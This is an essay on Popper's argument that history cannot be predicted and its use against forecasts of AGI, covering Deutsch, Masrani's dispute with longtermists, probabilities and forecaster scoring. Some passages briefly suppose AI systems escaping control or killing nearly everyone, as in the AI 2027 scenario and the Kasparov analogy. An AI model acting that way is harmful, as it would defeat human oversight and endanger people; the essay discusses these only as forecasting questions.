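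In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2024) discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling that has the same feature. Two kinds of household are scattered at random over a grid, and each household moves if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70 per cent, are of the other kind. Even with such weak preferences, the households end up in separate districts from one random starting arrangement after another, so someone running the simulation can predict the segregation without knowing where any household began. The model leaves out new ideas, but it shows how a large pattern can be easier to predict than the events that produce it.

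Other outcomes depend completely on a discovery. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases between two and three neutrons on average. If it released fewer than one, a chain reaction would die out, and there would have been no bomb over Hiroshima. Nobody knew the number until physicists measured it in 1939, so no historian writing in 1930 could have predicted the nuclear stand-off between America and the Soviet Union, however much he knew about the two countries.

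Mises Wire uses the gap to defend Marxists, though it rejects their view for other reasons. Even if nobody can know all the important developments in future history, people may know some of them, and the end of capitalism might be one. Somebody may yet discover how to save capitalism, but the mere possibility of an upset counts equally against every forecast, including safe ones. A historicist has to show that the outcome he predicts would survive the discoveries people are likely to make. Marx argued that the conflict of interest between owners and workers would get worse whatever anyone invented. Critics can examine that argument on its merits, and it turned out to be a bad one.

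Retreating to safer forecasts does not help a historicist much, because he wants forecasts to guide political action. As Graham Macdonald explains in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), Popper's opponents thought that knowing the law of a society's evolution justified large-scale political action to clear obstacles from its path. The forecast that capitalism will end one day may well hold whatever people discover, but it is no reason to start a revolution this year.

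### Malthus

Malthus comes closest to what Popper needs, a forecaster whose result really did hang on future discoveries. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he supposed that population, if nothing checks it, doubles every twenty-five years. He allowed that farmers might increase the food supply in each such period by as much as Britain then produced, which he thought was generous. He put the British population at 7 million and worked out the following figures, in millions:

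| Years from the start | People, if unchecked | People the food would support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus expected hunger, disease and what he called vice to keep Britain's population down to what the food supply could support, so he did not expect it ever to reach 112 million. He thought these checks would always make a comfortable life for everyone impossible.

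The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1798, and the average person eats better than people did then. Artificial fertiliser is the best example of the later knowledge that McDonough blames for the failure. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process, and perhaps half the people now alive eat food grown with the resulting fertiliser. Malthus's calculations were wrong because they left out Haber's process, which he could not have included because he wrote decades before chemists had worked out what plants do with nitrogen.

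The argument works so well here because Malthus's forecast had no end date and everybody had a strong motive to find the missing knowledge. But part of his failure had nothing to do with discoveries, because French couples were already having fewer children in his lifetime, by methods that were not new. The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers Malthus set out to refute, had also foreseen the broad outcome, predicting that people would learn to get far more food from the same land and would choose to limit their families. He got the general direction right without knowing anything about ammonia, but his grounds were hardly stronger than a confidence in progress, and Popper would have called him a prophet too.

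William Crookes, a British chemist, did better in 1898. He warned that the demand for wheat would outrun the supply within a few decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, and he left it to them to work out how. Haber found the solution eleven years later. Malthus could likewise have written his essay as a warning about what would happen unless farmers found better methods, and Popper would not have objected.

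### Which knowledge, and who accepts it?

McDonough notices a shift in Popper's wording. The first premise is that *human* knowledge influences history, but the second is that nobody can predict *scientific* knowledge. If history were mainly driven by some other kind of knowledge, such as insight into people or cultures, both premises would be true but the conclusion would not follow.

McDonough supports this with two stories. A thirteen-year-old thief learns that boys like him usually end up in prison, promises in church to reform, and comes back that night to rob the collection box. His uncle, a policeman for thirty-five years, had doubted that he would reform. In the other story, Mary learns from a psychiatrist that fear of intimacy makes her wreck her relationships, and then wrecks the next one in the same way. He concludes that new knowledge does not always change what happens, and that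 someone with a feeling for a person's character can foresee this.

The stories are good evidence against exaggerating the first premise, because people often learn things and carry on as before. They are weaker evidence for a special kind of intuition. The policeman has seen many boys like his nephew, and anyone could check his expectations against the records of the local court. Popper's argument does not apply to those expectations, because they do not depend on predicting any discovery.

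Popper can close the gap by limiting both premises to scientific knowledge, which has clearly influenced history enough for his argument. MacIntyre would instead extend the second premise, because he thinks the argument applies wherever people form radically new concepts. His examples are the invention of tragedy in Athens, Luther's doctrine that faith alone makes a sinner righteous before God, and Kant's theory of knowledge. If he is right, radically new ideas in culture are no easier to predict than those in physics.

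Herbert Marcuse, a Marxist philosopher, raised a different objection when he reviewed Popper in Partisan Review (1959). He agreed that knowledge has strongly influenced history, but only once people have accepted it, and he argued that a society accepts the knowledge that suits its needs and capabilities. Those needs and capabilities show up as observable trends, and Marcuse thought that historical prediction is never more than a projection of such trends. His argument has some merit. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning ball in the first century, and the Romans, who had slaves and little use for engines, did nothing with it.

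But a society's needs can only select from ideas that somebody has had. Europeans needed a cure for the plague for centuries and did not get one. Discoveries also create needs. Before 1939 hardly anyone wanted uranium except to colour glass and pottery, and a few years later governments were competing for control of the mines. Nobody could have predicted that from Marcuse's trends. Popper objected that trends last only as long as the conditions behind them, and this objection applies to Marcuse's whole method.

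### Unpredictable for other reasons

Much of what makes history hard to predict has nothing to do with discoveries, and MacIntyre lists three other causes. First, people cannot predict their own decisions before making them, and an observer who could predict everyone else's decisions would still not know his own, which may affect theirs. Second, competitors such as generals or negotiators try to predict one another while staying unpredictable themselves. Third, trivial accidents can have large effects, as when William III died from a fall after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

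MacIntyre's example from the Vietnam War shows how these causes combine. In 1968 Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell published a computer simulation of the war. They relied on official American figures, which the military had falsified. The Tet offensive, a surprise attack by the other side, then upset their predictions. They proposed to add the factors behind Tet to future versions of the simulation. MacIntyre objects that a complete list of the factors in a war exists only in hindsight.

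So Popper's conclusion could be largely true even if his argument for it were unsound. But it is also easy to overstate. Lohse considers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's claim that nobody can predict how an organisation will react to a tax reform, for example, because its reaction depends on a long internal history that outsiders cannot see. He replies that researchers find stable patterns in organisations without knowing every detail of their history or what their members are thinking. These patterns support rough predictions about which developments are likely. Lohse also doubts the popular comparison of societies with chaotic physical systems. A spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference in November 1989 led to the opening of the Berlin Wall that night, which looks like a tiny cause with an enormous effect. But showing that East Germany was chaotic in the mathematical sense would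 require equations that describe it, which nobody has.

Popper's fourth statement, that there can be no theoretical history, depends partly on what a theory is for. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim must predict successfully to count as an addition to scientific knowledge. By that standard, a theory of history that never predicts anything is not science. MacIntyre, by contrast, argues that an event can be explained afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it. Historians can explain why Luther's doctrine spread, although nobody could have announced that doctrine before Luther. He thinks that the best generalisations in social science hold only "characteristically and for the most part", and that exceptions do not show that they have failed.

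Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper's argument against several critics in 2004, but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. This is plausible because Popper has to assume that people will go on making discoveries and that these will go on changing their lives, which is itself a large claim about the course of history. A government that managed to suppress all new ideas would make his first two premises irrelevant.

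MacIntyre thinks no government could make a society predictable. It would need an organisation whose own behaviour was predictable, and studies of companies suggest that organisations work well only when they leave their members room to improvise. He grants that a regime that tried could last a very long time before its rigidity brought it down. He also admits that his claim is a social prediction and could fail like any other.

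## How is the argument used against forecasts of AI?

David Deutsch did more than anyone to carry Popper's argument into the debate about AI. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody can predict the future of civilisation, because it depends on future knowledge. He divides talk about the future into two kinds and does not dismiss all of it as worthless.

### Prediction and prophecy

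Deutsch defines a prediction as a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy as a claim to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. A good explanation is hard to change without spoiling it. One of his examples is the tilt of the earth's axis, which explains the seasons. With a different angle, the theory gives the wrong length for a day in June, whereas a myth that blames winter on a grieving goddess works equally well with a different goddess. Popper used "prophecy" for any unconditional prediction, so an eclipse forecast is a prophecy in his sense but a prediction in Deutsch's.

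Deutsch's main example is someone in 1900 forecasting how people will produce energy. Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier, and nobody knew that it could supply useful power. The forecaster would have left out nuclear power, and Deutsch says this was unavoidable, because predicting the discovery would have amounted to making it. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster somehow learns that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might conclude that people will burn far less coal after about 1950, so carbon dioxide will not build up in the air. This would also be wrong, because the forecaster would not know that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

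The example is more convincing about the social effects of nuclear power than about nuclear power itself. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933 and countries later fight a war with atomic bombs. Wells had read a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had helped to show how much energy radioactive atoms give off. Wells knew nothing about neutrons or chain reactions, and the date was a lucky guess, but he had good reason to think that the energy was there and that people would try to release it. So the forecaster of 1900 was only a few years too early to foresee nuclear power in outline. Wells was much less accurate about its social effects, since he thought it would put an end to war.

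Deutsch admits that nobody can know for certain which parts of the future will depend on new knowledge. Astronomers predict the orbit of Mars by assuming that nothing will interfere with it, but people might one day learn how to move Mars and have a reason to do so. Deutsch still accepts the prediction because human life would have to change enormously before that happened. This is a sensible judgement about what people are likely to learn and when, and forecasters of AI make judgements of the same kind.

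Deutsch even accepts some predictions about history that include a date. He praises *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, an essay by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, because it explained why the Soviet system could not last. Deutsch says Amalrik was only five years out, although the Soviet Union lasted until the end of 1991 and Amalrik had expected a war with China to bring it down. But when Walker reminded Deutsch of a passage in his own book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) about people conquering ageing within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch replied that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, that was a prophecy and a mistake. He would defend only the claim that nothing known in biology or physics makes ageing unavoidable. The difference seems to be that Amalrik described weaknesses the Soviet Union already had, while a date for the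 end of ageing depends on future discoveries.

A claim that nobody will discover anything important can also be a prophecy. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that the more important laws of physics had all been found. Relativity and quantum theory followed within about a decade, and one of Michelson's experiments became part of the evidence for relativity.

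### From the Singularity to *AI 2027*

Deutsch applied the argument to AI in a talk to the Oxford Transhumanists on 10 March 2011. Readers criticized the talk in *david deutsch on how to think about the future* on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. By their account, Deutsch said that science cannot predict "any phenomenon whose course is going to be affected by the growth of knowledge". This goes further than Popper, who ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge may influence the result. Deutsch also defined an AI as a machine that creates new knowledge, and argued that nobody could keep such a machine fully under control without predicting its ideas.

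Others used the argument against the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines will improve so fast that people can no longer foresee what happens next. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone applied it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts technology from what he regards as laws of exponential progress. Perone objects to people presenting these predictions as science, but not to the predictions themselves, some of which he finds impressive. This limited objection is close to what Popper's argument supports.

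Silcox's *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between what Popper called technological prediction and what he called prophecy. People would have to build the machines, so engineers could advise on how to do it. But if the machines surpass human reason, nobody can use that reason to work out what they will do.

Masrani's target was longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the very distant future, because far more people may live then than are alive now. Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism*, challenged the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in December 2020, and the dispute ran on until the following July. Greaves and MacAskill give several estimates of how many people are still to come. In the largest, people and digital minds fill the Milky Way for 10¹¹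 centuries with 10³⁴ lives in each, which makes

10¹¹ × 10³⁴ = 10⁴⁵ lives.

With numbers like these, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction seems to outweigh anything else a person could do. Many longtermists regard AI as the largest risk of extinction.

Masrani replied in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* that the estimates extend present trends without limit. He accused longtermists of believing in a "Law of Inevitable Technological Progress", under which GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had to be a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2. He wrote that it was reasonable to forecast that the sun will not explode tomorrow, but completely nonsensical to forecast that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years".

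Max Daniel argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of problem. Masrani answered that climatologists have laws, such as the one that relates the temperature of air to the water vapour it can hold, while forecasters of AI have only trends. This difference is real but smaller than he suggests, because how warm the world will be in 2100 depends partly on how much coal and oil people burn, and therefore on whether somebody invents something cheaper. Masrani himself accepts the statistician Nate Silver's doubts about most detailed climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead.

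Masrani continued to make the case with Ben Chugg, his co-host on the podcast *Increments*. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), an episode of the show Doom Debates, they argued with its host about whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything.

Brett Hall then made a long series of videos about *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes, month by month, how companies use AI to speed up AI research until they have superintelligence at the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the machines kill nearly everyone by 2030. Many critics thought the dates were too early. Hall's followers think this criticism misses the main fault, because a scenario set ten years later would still assume that its writers knew where the growth of knowledge was heading.

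### An argument that proves too much

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi gives a blunter version of the argument in a video clip, quoted at length in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). People who fear superintelligence expect machines to build smarter machines, which then build still smarter ones. Hattiangadi objects that nobody can say what operations a machine would need to carry out to do this, since anyone who knew would have done it already. She concludes that there is "no rational basis for concern".

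Olle Häggström, a mathematician who works at the same institute in Stockholm, points out that the only fact about superintelligence her argument uses is that it does not exist yet. The argument would therefore rule out forecasts of every future technology. Economists expect growth to come mainly from new and better technology, so their growth forecasts would have no rational basis either. The letter that Albert Einstein drafted with Leo Szilard and signed in August 1939, to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, would also have had no rational basis.

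The letter to Roosevelt is a good test of Hattiangadi's argument and Deutsch's distinction. It called such bombs conceivable but not certain, and suggested that one might be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to travel by ship. The suggestion about weight was wrong, because nobody had yet designed a bomb. Roosevelt was still right to take the warning seriously. Hattiangadi's argument doesn't allow for this, but Deutsch's distinction does. By August 1939 physicists had split uranium, and they knew that the process released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. The warning followed from this good explanation of how a bomb might work.

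Anyone who wants to use Popper against forecasts of AGI therefore has to say why AGI is unlike the bomb in 1939. The most defensible version goes as follows:

1. Nobody can predict the content of an idea before somebody has it.
2. Nobody can build AGI without at least one important idea that nobody has had yet.
3. When AGI will arrive, and how it will behave, depend on what that idea is.
4. Nobody has a good explanation from which the date or the behaviour follows without the idea.
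5. Therefore nobody can predict by rational methods when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

Only the first premise is Popper's. The others are claims about AI that need their own arguments. The fourth matters most for predicting dates, because logic alone does not rule out evidence about when people will answer a question. The second separates AGI from the bomb, and most of the quarrel between Deutsch's followers and AI researchers is about this premise.

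### Can present machines create knowledge?

Deutsch's followers usually defend the second premise by arguing that present AI systems cannot create knowledge, no matter how large they are made. In 2012 Deutsch said that hoping to build an AGI before knowing how one would work is like "expecting skyscrapers to fly". He thinks philosophers must first explain how people come up with explanations and criticise them.

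Velthoven and Marcus (2024) state the argument most fully in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*. They describe a program that learns to tell cats from dogs. Engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures, penalise it for wrong answers and adjust its parameters until it makes fewer mistakes. The engineers can then expect the program to do well on new pictures that resemble the old ones and badly on pictures that don't. Velthoven and Marcus compare the program to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected food every time it saw the farmer until the day he came to wring its neck. They think language models learn in much the same way, by filling in missing words, and conclude that AI can help scientists as a calculator does but cannot itself formulate new explanations.

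Popper's own philosophy gives a reason to doubt this. As Velthoven and Marcus say, he did not care whether a theory started as a guess, only whether it survived criticism. If so, a program trained on old data might still produce a good new guess, and one has to look at its output to find out. Making something also does not always require understanding it first. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines, and natural selection produced human minds without anyone understanding them.

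The claim about machines is independent of Popper's premise that nobody can predict new ideas. Someone could accept the premise and also believe that present machines have new ideas, in which case the machines make the future harder to predict. Someone else could reject Popper's argument and still expect language models to lead nowhere, for example because their progress had stalled. The claim is also riskier than the premise, which is a tautology, because the next model could show the claim to be false.

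### Forecasts without blueprints

The usual reply to the Popperians is that most forecasts of AI are not predictions of what anyone will discover. One example is a capability forecast that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to finish, without help, half the programming tasks that take an expert a week. A person can make this forecast without knowing how the system will work, and anyone with a set of such tasks can check it.

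In a dispute with Hall, Masrani has conceded that it is possible to predict that somebody will have a theory without predicting what the theory says. He writes in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that of course we can predict behaviour, and that we do it all the time. He predicts that Hall will either rebut his argument or publicly change his mind, because that is how critical rationalists, as Popper's followers call themselves, behave. He adds that he hopes somebody will create a little knowledge between his post and Hall's. If Hall did write a rebuttal, Masrani could not have stated its arguments in advance, but he could have predicted that there would be one.

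The concession is small, because Masrani's prediction allows for two opposite outcomes, fails only if Hall says nothing, and rests on long acquaintance with how people like Hall argue. But after conceding this much, he can no longer dismiss a forecast merely because it depends on someone having a new idea. He has to ask what the forecaster knows about the people expected to have that idea.

### Kasparov's moves

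Deutsch's critics on LessWrong argued that people could know that a superintelligent machine would defeat them without knowing how. They gave the example of an ordinary chess player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. The player cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because if he could, he would be as good as Kasparov. But he can still be almost sure of losing.

It is possible to say how sure the player should be. Under the rating system that chess federations use, a player's expected score in one game is

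E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is his rating minus his opponent's, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Against a club player rated 1600, *d* is 1251 and *E* is about 0.9993. The club player can expect to take one point from roughly every 1,340 games. Nobody needs to know a single move to work this out.

A defender of Deutsch replied that predicting a win for Kasparov is not prophecy, because it applies an existing understanding of chess. People know the rules, what Kasparov wants and how he has done against thousands of opponents. The defender accepted that people can also predict small amounts of new knowledge in a familiar field. For example, a novelist who has nearly finished a book can predict that she will complete it, even if she hasn't settled the whole plot. But he thought none of this helped with large-scale predictions that depend on new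 types of knowledge. Nobody has watched an AGI play, and the contest the critics had in mind has no agreed rules.

He was right about the limits of the analogy, but it does give us reason to believe that *if* a machine were much better than people at getting what it wanted, and wanted something incompatible with their survival, they would probably lose. Because the chess example starts with Kasparov already at the board, it doesn't help us predict whether anyone will build such a machine, when, or what it would want.

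### Forecasts that wait for an idea

Popper's argument applies most strongly to forecasts that depend on a breakthrough nobody can yet describe. A company doesn't rely on such a breakthrough when it plans to train a larger model by a known method and predicts how well the model will do on a known test. Its prediction may still fail because the improvement may stop, but Popper's objection to trends covers that. The argument applies much more strongly to a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035, if Deutsch is right that AGI needs a new theory of how people create explanations. Anyone predicting that AGI will or won't arrive by then would need evidence about how soon somebody will find a theory when nobody knows what it looks like.

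Forecasting how dangerous AGI will be is also difficult because the danger depends partly on methods for controlling AI that researchers have not invented yet. A forecaster who says these methods will fail is in the same position as Rutherford in 1933, when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. His mistake does not show that the methods will succeed.

*AI 2027* forecasts both particular breakthroughs and rates of progress. In March 2027, AI systems help a fictional company to two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in strings of numbers instead of written words, and the other trains a model on the results of its own slower and more careful work. Both ideas were already in print when the scenario came out, so readers can look them up and judge how promising they are. Popper would have expected this, because the scenario could hardly have described an idea that nobody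 had had. After that, the scenario relies increasingly on rates of progress. By September, research on better methods is going about fifty times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. This forecast involves no contradiction, but it assumes that there are enough good ideas left to find at that speed.

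## Does the argument rule out probabilities?

Most people who forecast AI give probabilities rather than say what will happen. They might give a 50 per cent chance of AGI by some year, or a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone. Each probability is a credence, or degree of belief, and people can hold one without knowing what anybody will discover. If Popper's argument applies only to people who claim to know the future, it does not seem to apply to these forecasters.

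### Deutsch's stronger claim

Deutsch thinks the argument rules out probabilities too. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he wrote, in a sentence Zender quotes, that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. He told the Oxford Transhumanists much the same in 2011. According to *david deutsch on how to think about the future*, he contrasted the future of humanity with Russian roulette. Someone who spins a revolver with one bullet in six chambers knows every possible outcome and enough about revolvers to give each chamber the same chance. Nobody can list the possible outcomes of the next century, because some depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

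Popper's arguments do not rule out assigning probabilities to future discoveries. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance to a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040 does not claim to have the cure, so neither Popper's formal proof nor his one-line argument applies.

Deutsch needs the further premise that a probability is worth having only if it follows from a good explanation. He takes this premise from his general theory of knowledge. He told Walker that he does not object to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. But he rejects the view that people learn by raising their credence in true theories and lowering it in false ones, because he thinks theories do not have probabilities. He cites in support a result that Popper and the philosopher David Miller proved in the 1980s.

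A die roll illustrates the result. Let H be "the die shows a six" and E be "the die shows an even number". Learning E raises the probability of H from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split H into "H or E", which E already implies, and "H or not-E", which they regard as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence. That second part is true if the die shows 1, 3, 5 or 6, so its initial probability is 2/3. Given E, only a six makes it true, so its probability falls to 1/3. They concluded that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond that evidence. Other philosophers doubt that "H or not-E" correctly identifies that part. Either way, a gambler who hears that the number is even should still price a bet on six at 1/3, so the result gives forecasters no reason to stop using probabilities.

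Some useful probabilities also seem to break Deutsch's rule. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. Investors routinely use this figure, even though nobody knows beforehand which drugs will work and finding out produces new knowledge. Deutsch could answer that each trial tests a stated question with two possible answers, so it involves no radically new idea. But then he would also have to allow probabilities for stated questions about AI, at least where forecasters have a similar record of past cases.

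### Asteroids and AI

Deutsch's contrast between good and bad probabilities is clearest in his remarks on Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million. When Walker asked whether people should use such estimates to decide which risks to address, Deutsch said "absolutely not", but he made an exception for rocks from the asteroid belt. Astronomers can calculate the probability that one will hit the earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how such rocks move. He thinks nobody can estimate the probability for a rock from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets, or from another galaxy.

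Deutsch is probably too strict about the distant objects. Craters on the earth and the moon record past impacts wherever the rocks came from, so geologists can put a rough limit on the total rate without explaining each source. He is also too generous about the nearby ones. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, and over a thousand years the chance of a collision will depend heavily on how much better people get at deflecting asteroids. By Deutsch's own rule, nobody can know that chance, and astronomers can calculate only the probability of an impact assuming nobody intervenes.

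Ord's one in six has no such condition, because he tried to allow for how people will respond as the risks grow. That makes it much harder to estimate, which is a good reason to trust it less than the astronomers' figure.

Masrani wants people to go further and compare subjective probabilities only with other subjective ones, never with those derived from data. This rule would stop anyone from setting Ord's one in ten for AI beside his one in a million for asteroids as though both came from the same kind of evidence. But it is hard to follow, because a foundation with ten million pounds to divide between tracking asteroids and making AI safe has to compare the two risks somehow, even if it never writes down a number.

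### The coin flip

Masrani's dispute with the longtermists was partly about where such numbers come from. *Against longtermism* (Masrani, 2020) warned that people could justify cutting off any charity by fiddling with the numbers. Masrani posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, and also defended Popper's argument there. A commenter called axioman objected that future knowledge is easy to predict probabilistically. For example, if he flips a coin now, there is a 50 per cent chance that in a minute he will know that it landed heads.

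Masrani answered that this predicts only that axioman will have some knowledge, not what it will be. Max Daniel replied that everyone expects to know the result in a minute, whatever they think of the coin, so someone who puts heads at 50 per cent rather than 90 is also predicting what he is likely to learn. Daniel was right about this, but both possible results of a coin flip are familiar in advance, so the example doesn't show how to give a probability to an idea that nobody has thought of.

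Masrani had a different objection, that the set of possible futures is infinite. Tomorrow somebody might shout any whole number, and each number makes a different future. Ben Chugg challenged the longtermists to write down a probability measure, a rule that assigns consistent probabilities to sets of these futures. Daniel pointed out that this could mean either that no such measure exists or that nobody has a good reason to choose one measure over another. The first claim is false, since mathematicians define probabilities on infinite sets all the time. Suppose a radioactive atom has a half-life of 20 minutes. It could decay at any of infinitely many moments, but the chance that it will do so within the next 10 minutes is

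1 − 2^(−10/20) ≈ 0.29.

Masrani had meant the second claim. He had said in an earlier comment that data give people something to fit a measure to and a way of being wrong, and that without data there is no reason to prefer one measure over another. Daniel thought this objection would also stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party. His housemate might shout any number there too, but Daniel could ignore that and think only about the number of guests. He argued that a longtermist can likewise ignore nearly everything about the future except, say, the year transformative AI arrives. He added that someone with no data who feels 60 per cent sure a coin will land heads may be foolish, but is not talking nonsense, because other people can bet against him.

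In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani replied that probabilities are tools. People give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because this works, and they might choose other numbers if someone dropped the die in sand. They need either data or a physical theory to defend their choice. Physicists have a theory of radioactive decay, and a host has rough data on how reliable his friends are. Masrani thinks nobody has either for the distant future of society, and that Popper showed no such theory is possible.

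He also brought in the Pasadena game, an imaginary gamble whose average payoff depends on the order in which one adds up the possible payoffs. If ordering a pizza has any chance of leading to this game, ordering it has no expected value. This is a real difficulty for people who compare actions by their average payoffs, but it does not affect probabilities, since the chance of ending up in the game could still be exactly one in a trillion.

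Masrani's practical view is more reasonable than Deutsch's ban because it makes the choice of a probability depend on evidence, which comes in degrees. But his opponents can also use it against him. If people should judge probabilities by how well they work, they can test forecasters' probabilities in the same way, including those that rest mostly on judgement.

### What a number adds

When Masrani and Chugg went on Doom Debates in 2024, the host, Liron Shapira, asked them for their "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Chugg declined, saying his answer would change wildly from day to day and he would not bet on it. Masrani called such numbers meaningless, but said he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture. He also agreed that humanity's prospects would not have seemed solid to him on the worst night of the Cuban missile crisis. So he does rank risks, and he would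 even accept a ten-point scale for strength of belief, as long as nobody called it probability and compared it with a count of volcanic eruptions.

Chugg argued that the number adds nothing to the discussion. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of nuclear war at one in ten and another at one in fifty. They will ask each other why, and from then on they will talk about armies and incentives. The reasons do matter more than the number, but without numbers the two analysts might never notice that they disagree. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

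Bets can also bring out a number that somebody would rather not state. Shapira offered to put up $1,000 against $10 on the coming American presidential election and let his guests choose the candidate. Chugg accepted, and granted that if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000 he would at some point refuse. A commenter on *david deutsch on how to think about the future* had turned this into a general argument. Force someone to choose between a ticket that pays *p* if X happens and one that pays *q* if it does not, and vary the amounts until he switches. At that point his credence in X is

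q / (p + q).

If he switches when the first ticket pays £300 and the second £100, his credence is 100/400, or 25 per cent.

In real life nobody has to take either ticket. A cautious person might bet on AGI by 2040 only at odds of 4 to 1 or better, bet against it only at evens or better, and refuse everything in between. Her credence is then between 20 and 50 per cent, and betting does not require her to be more exact. Bets therefore show that most people have at least rough credences about the future, including people who dislike the word, but not that those credences are reliable.

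### Scoring forecasters

A single forecast of 70 per cent is never simply right or wrong, but a large number of forecasts can be tested together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the events to which she gives 70 per cent happen, and likewise for her other numbers. If half of the events happen, someone who says 50 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't tell people which events are more likely.

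The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, deals with this. For each question, take the forecast probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)².

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions. She gives 80 per cent to five events, of which four happen, and 20 per cent to the other five, of which one happens. She leaned the right way eight times, and each of those costs her 0.2² = 0.04. The two surprises cost 0.8² = 0.64 each. Her score is

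(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

| Forecaster | Score on the same ten questions |
|---|---|
| 80 or 20 per cent, as above | 0.16 |
| Leans the same way, but always with certainty (100 or 0 per cent) | 0.20 |
| Always 50 per cent | 0.25 |

The score rewards her for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and penalises the second forecaster for hiding his doubts.

Tests of this kind refute the strongest version of the objection to probabilities. *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* argued in 2021 that people can plainly predict many things better than chance, so an argument that implies otherwise proves too much. In the 2024 debate Shapira cited Manifold, a site where users bet on questions they write themselves. Events priced at 70 per cent had happened about 68 per cent of the time, and many of the questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, had no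 obvious set of past cases to base a forecast on. Masrani answered that it is easy to be well calibrated on easy questions, and that he could predict plenty of flights next Christmas. This is fair, and it is why forecasters should compare Brier scores only on the same questions. He also said that the good results came from questions that closed within a year or so, and that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, has little faith in predictions more than ten years ahead.

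### One event that has not happened

Scores are much less useful for forecasts of human extinction. People could work them out only if extinction didn't happen. If it hasn't happened by 2100, a forecaster who gave it a 10 per cent chance by then scores 0.01, and one who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.0001. That single result hardly shows which of them judged the risk better.

Asking about many rare disasters instead of one helps less than one might hope. When an event's true chance is *t* and a forecaster says *p*, her error adds (*p* − *t*)² to her score on average. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent and she says 3 per cent, she exaggerates the risk thirtyfold, but this adds only 0.029² to her score, or less than a thousandth of a point per question, so she could have one of the best records in the world and still be badly wrong about catastrophes.

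The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this part of a wider case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, known as the reference class, have had accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor considered several reference classes for AI, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, and concluded that we can learn little from any of them about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Nor does anyone have a theory for calculating the risk, as astronomers do for asteroids. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement alone, and they think governments should not base policy on such estimates.

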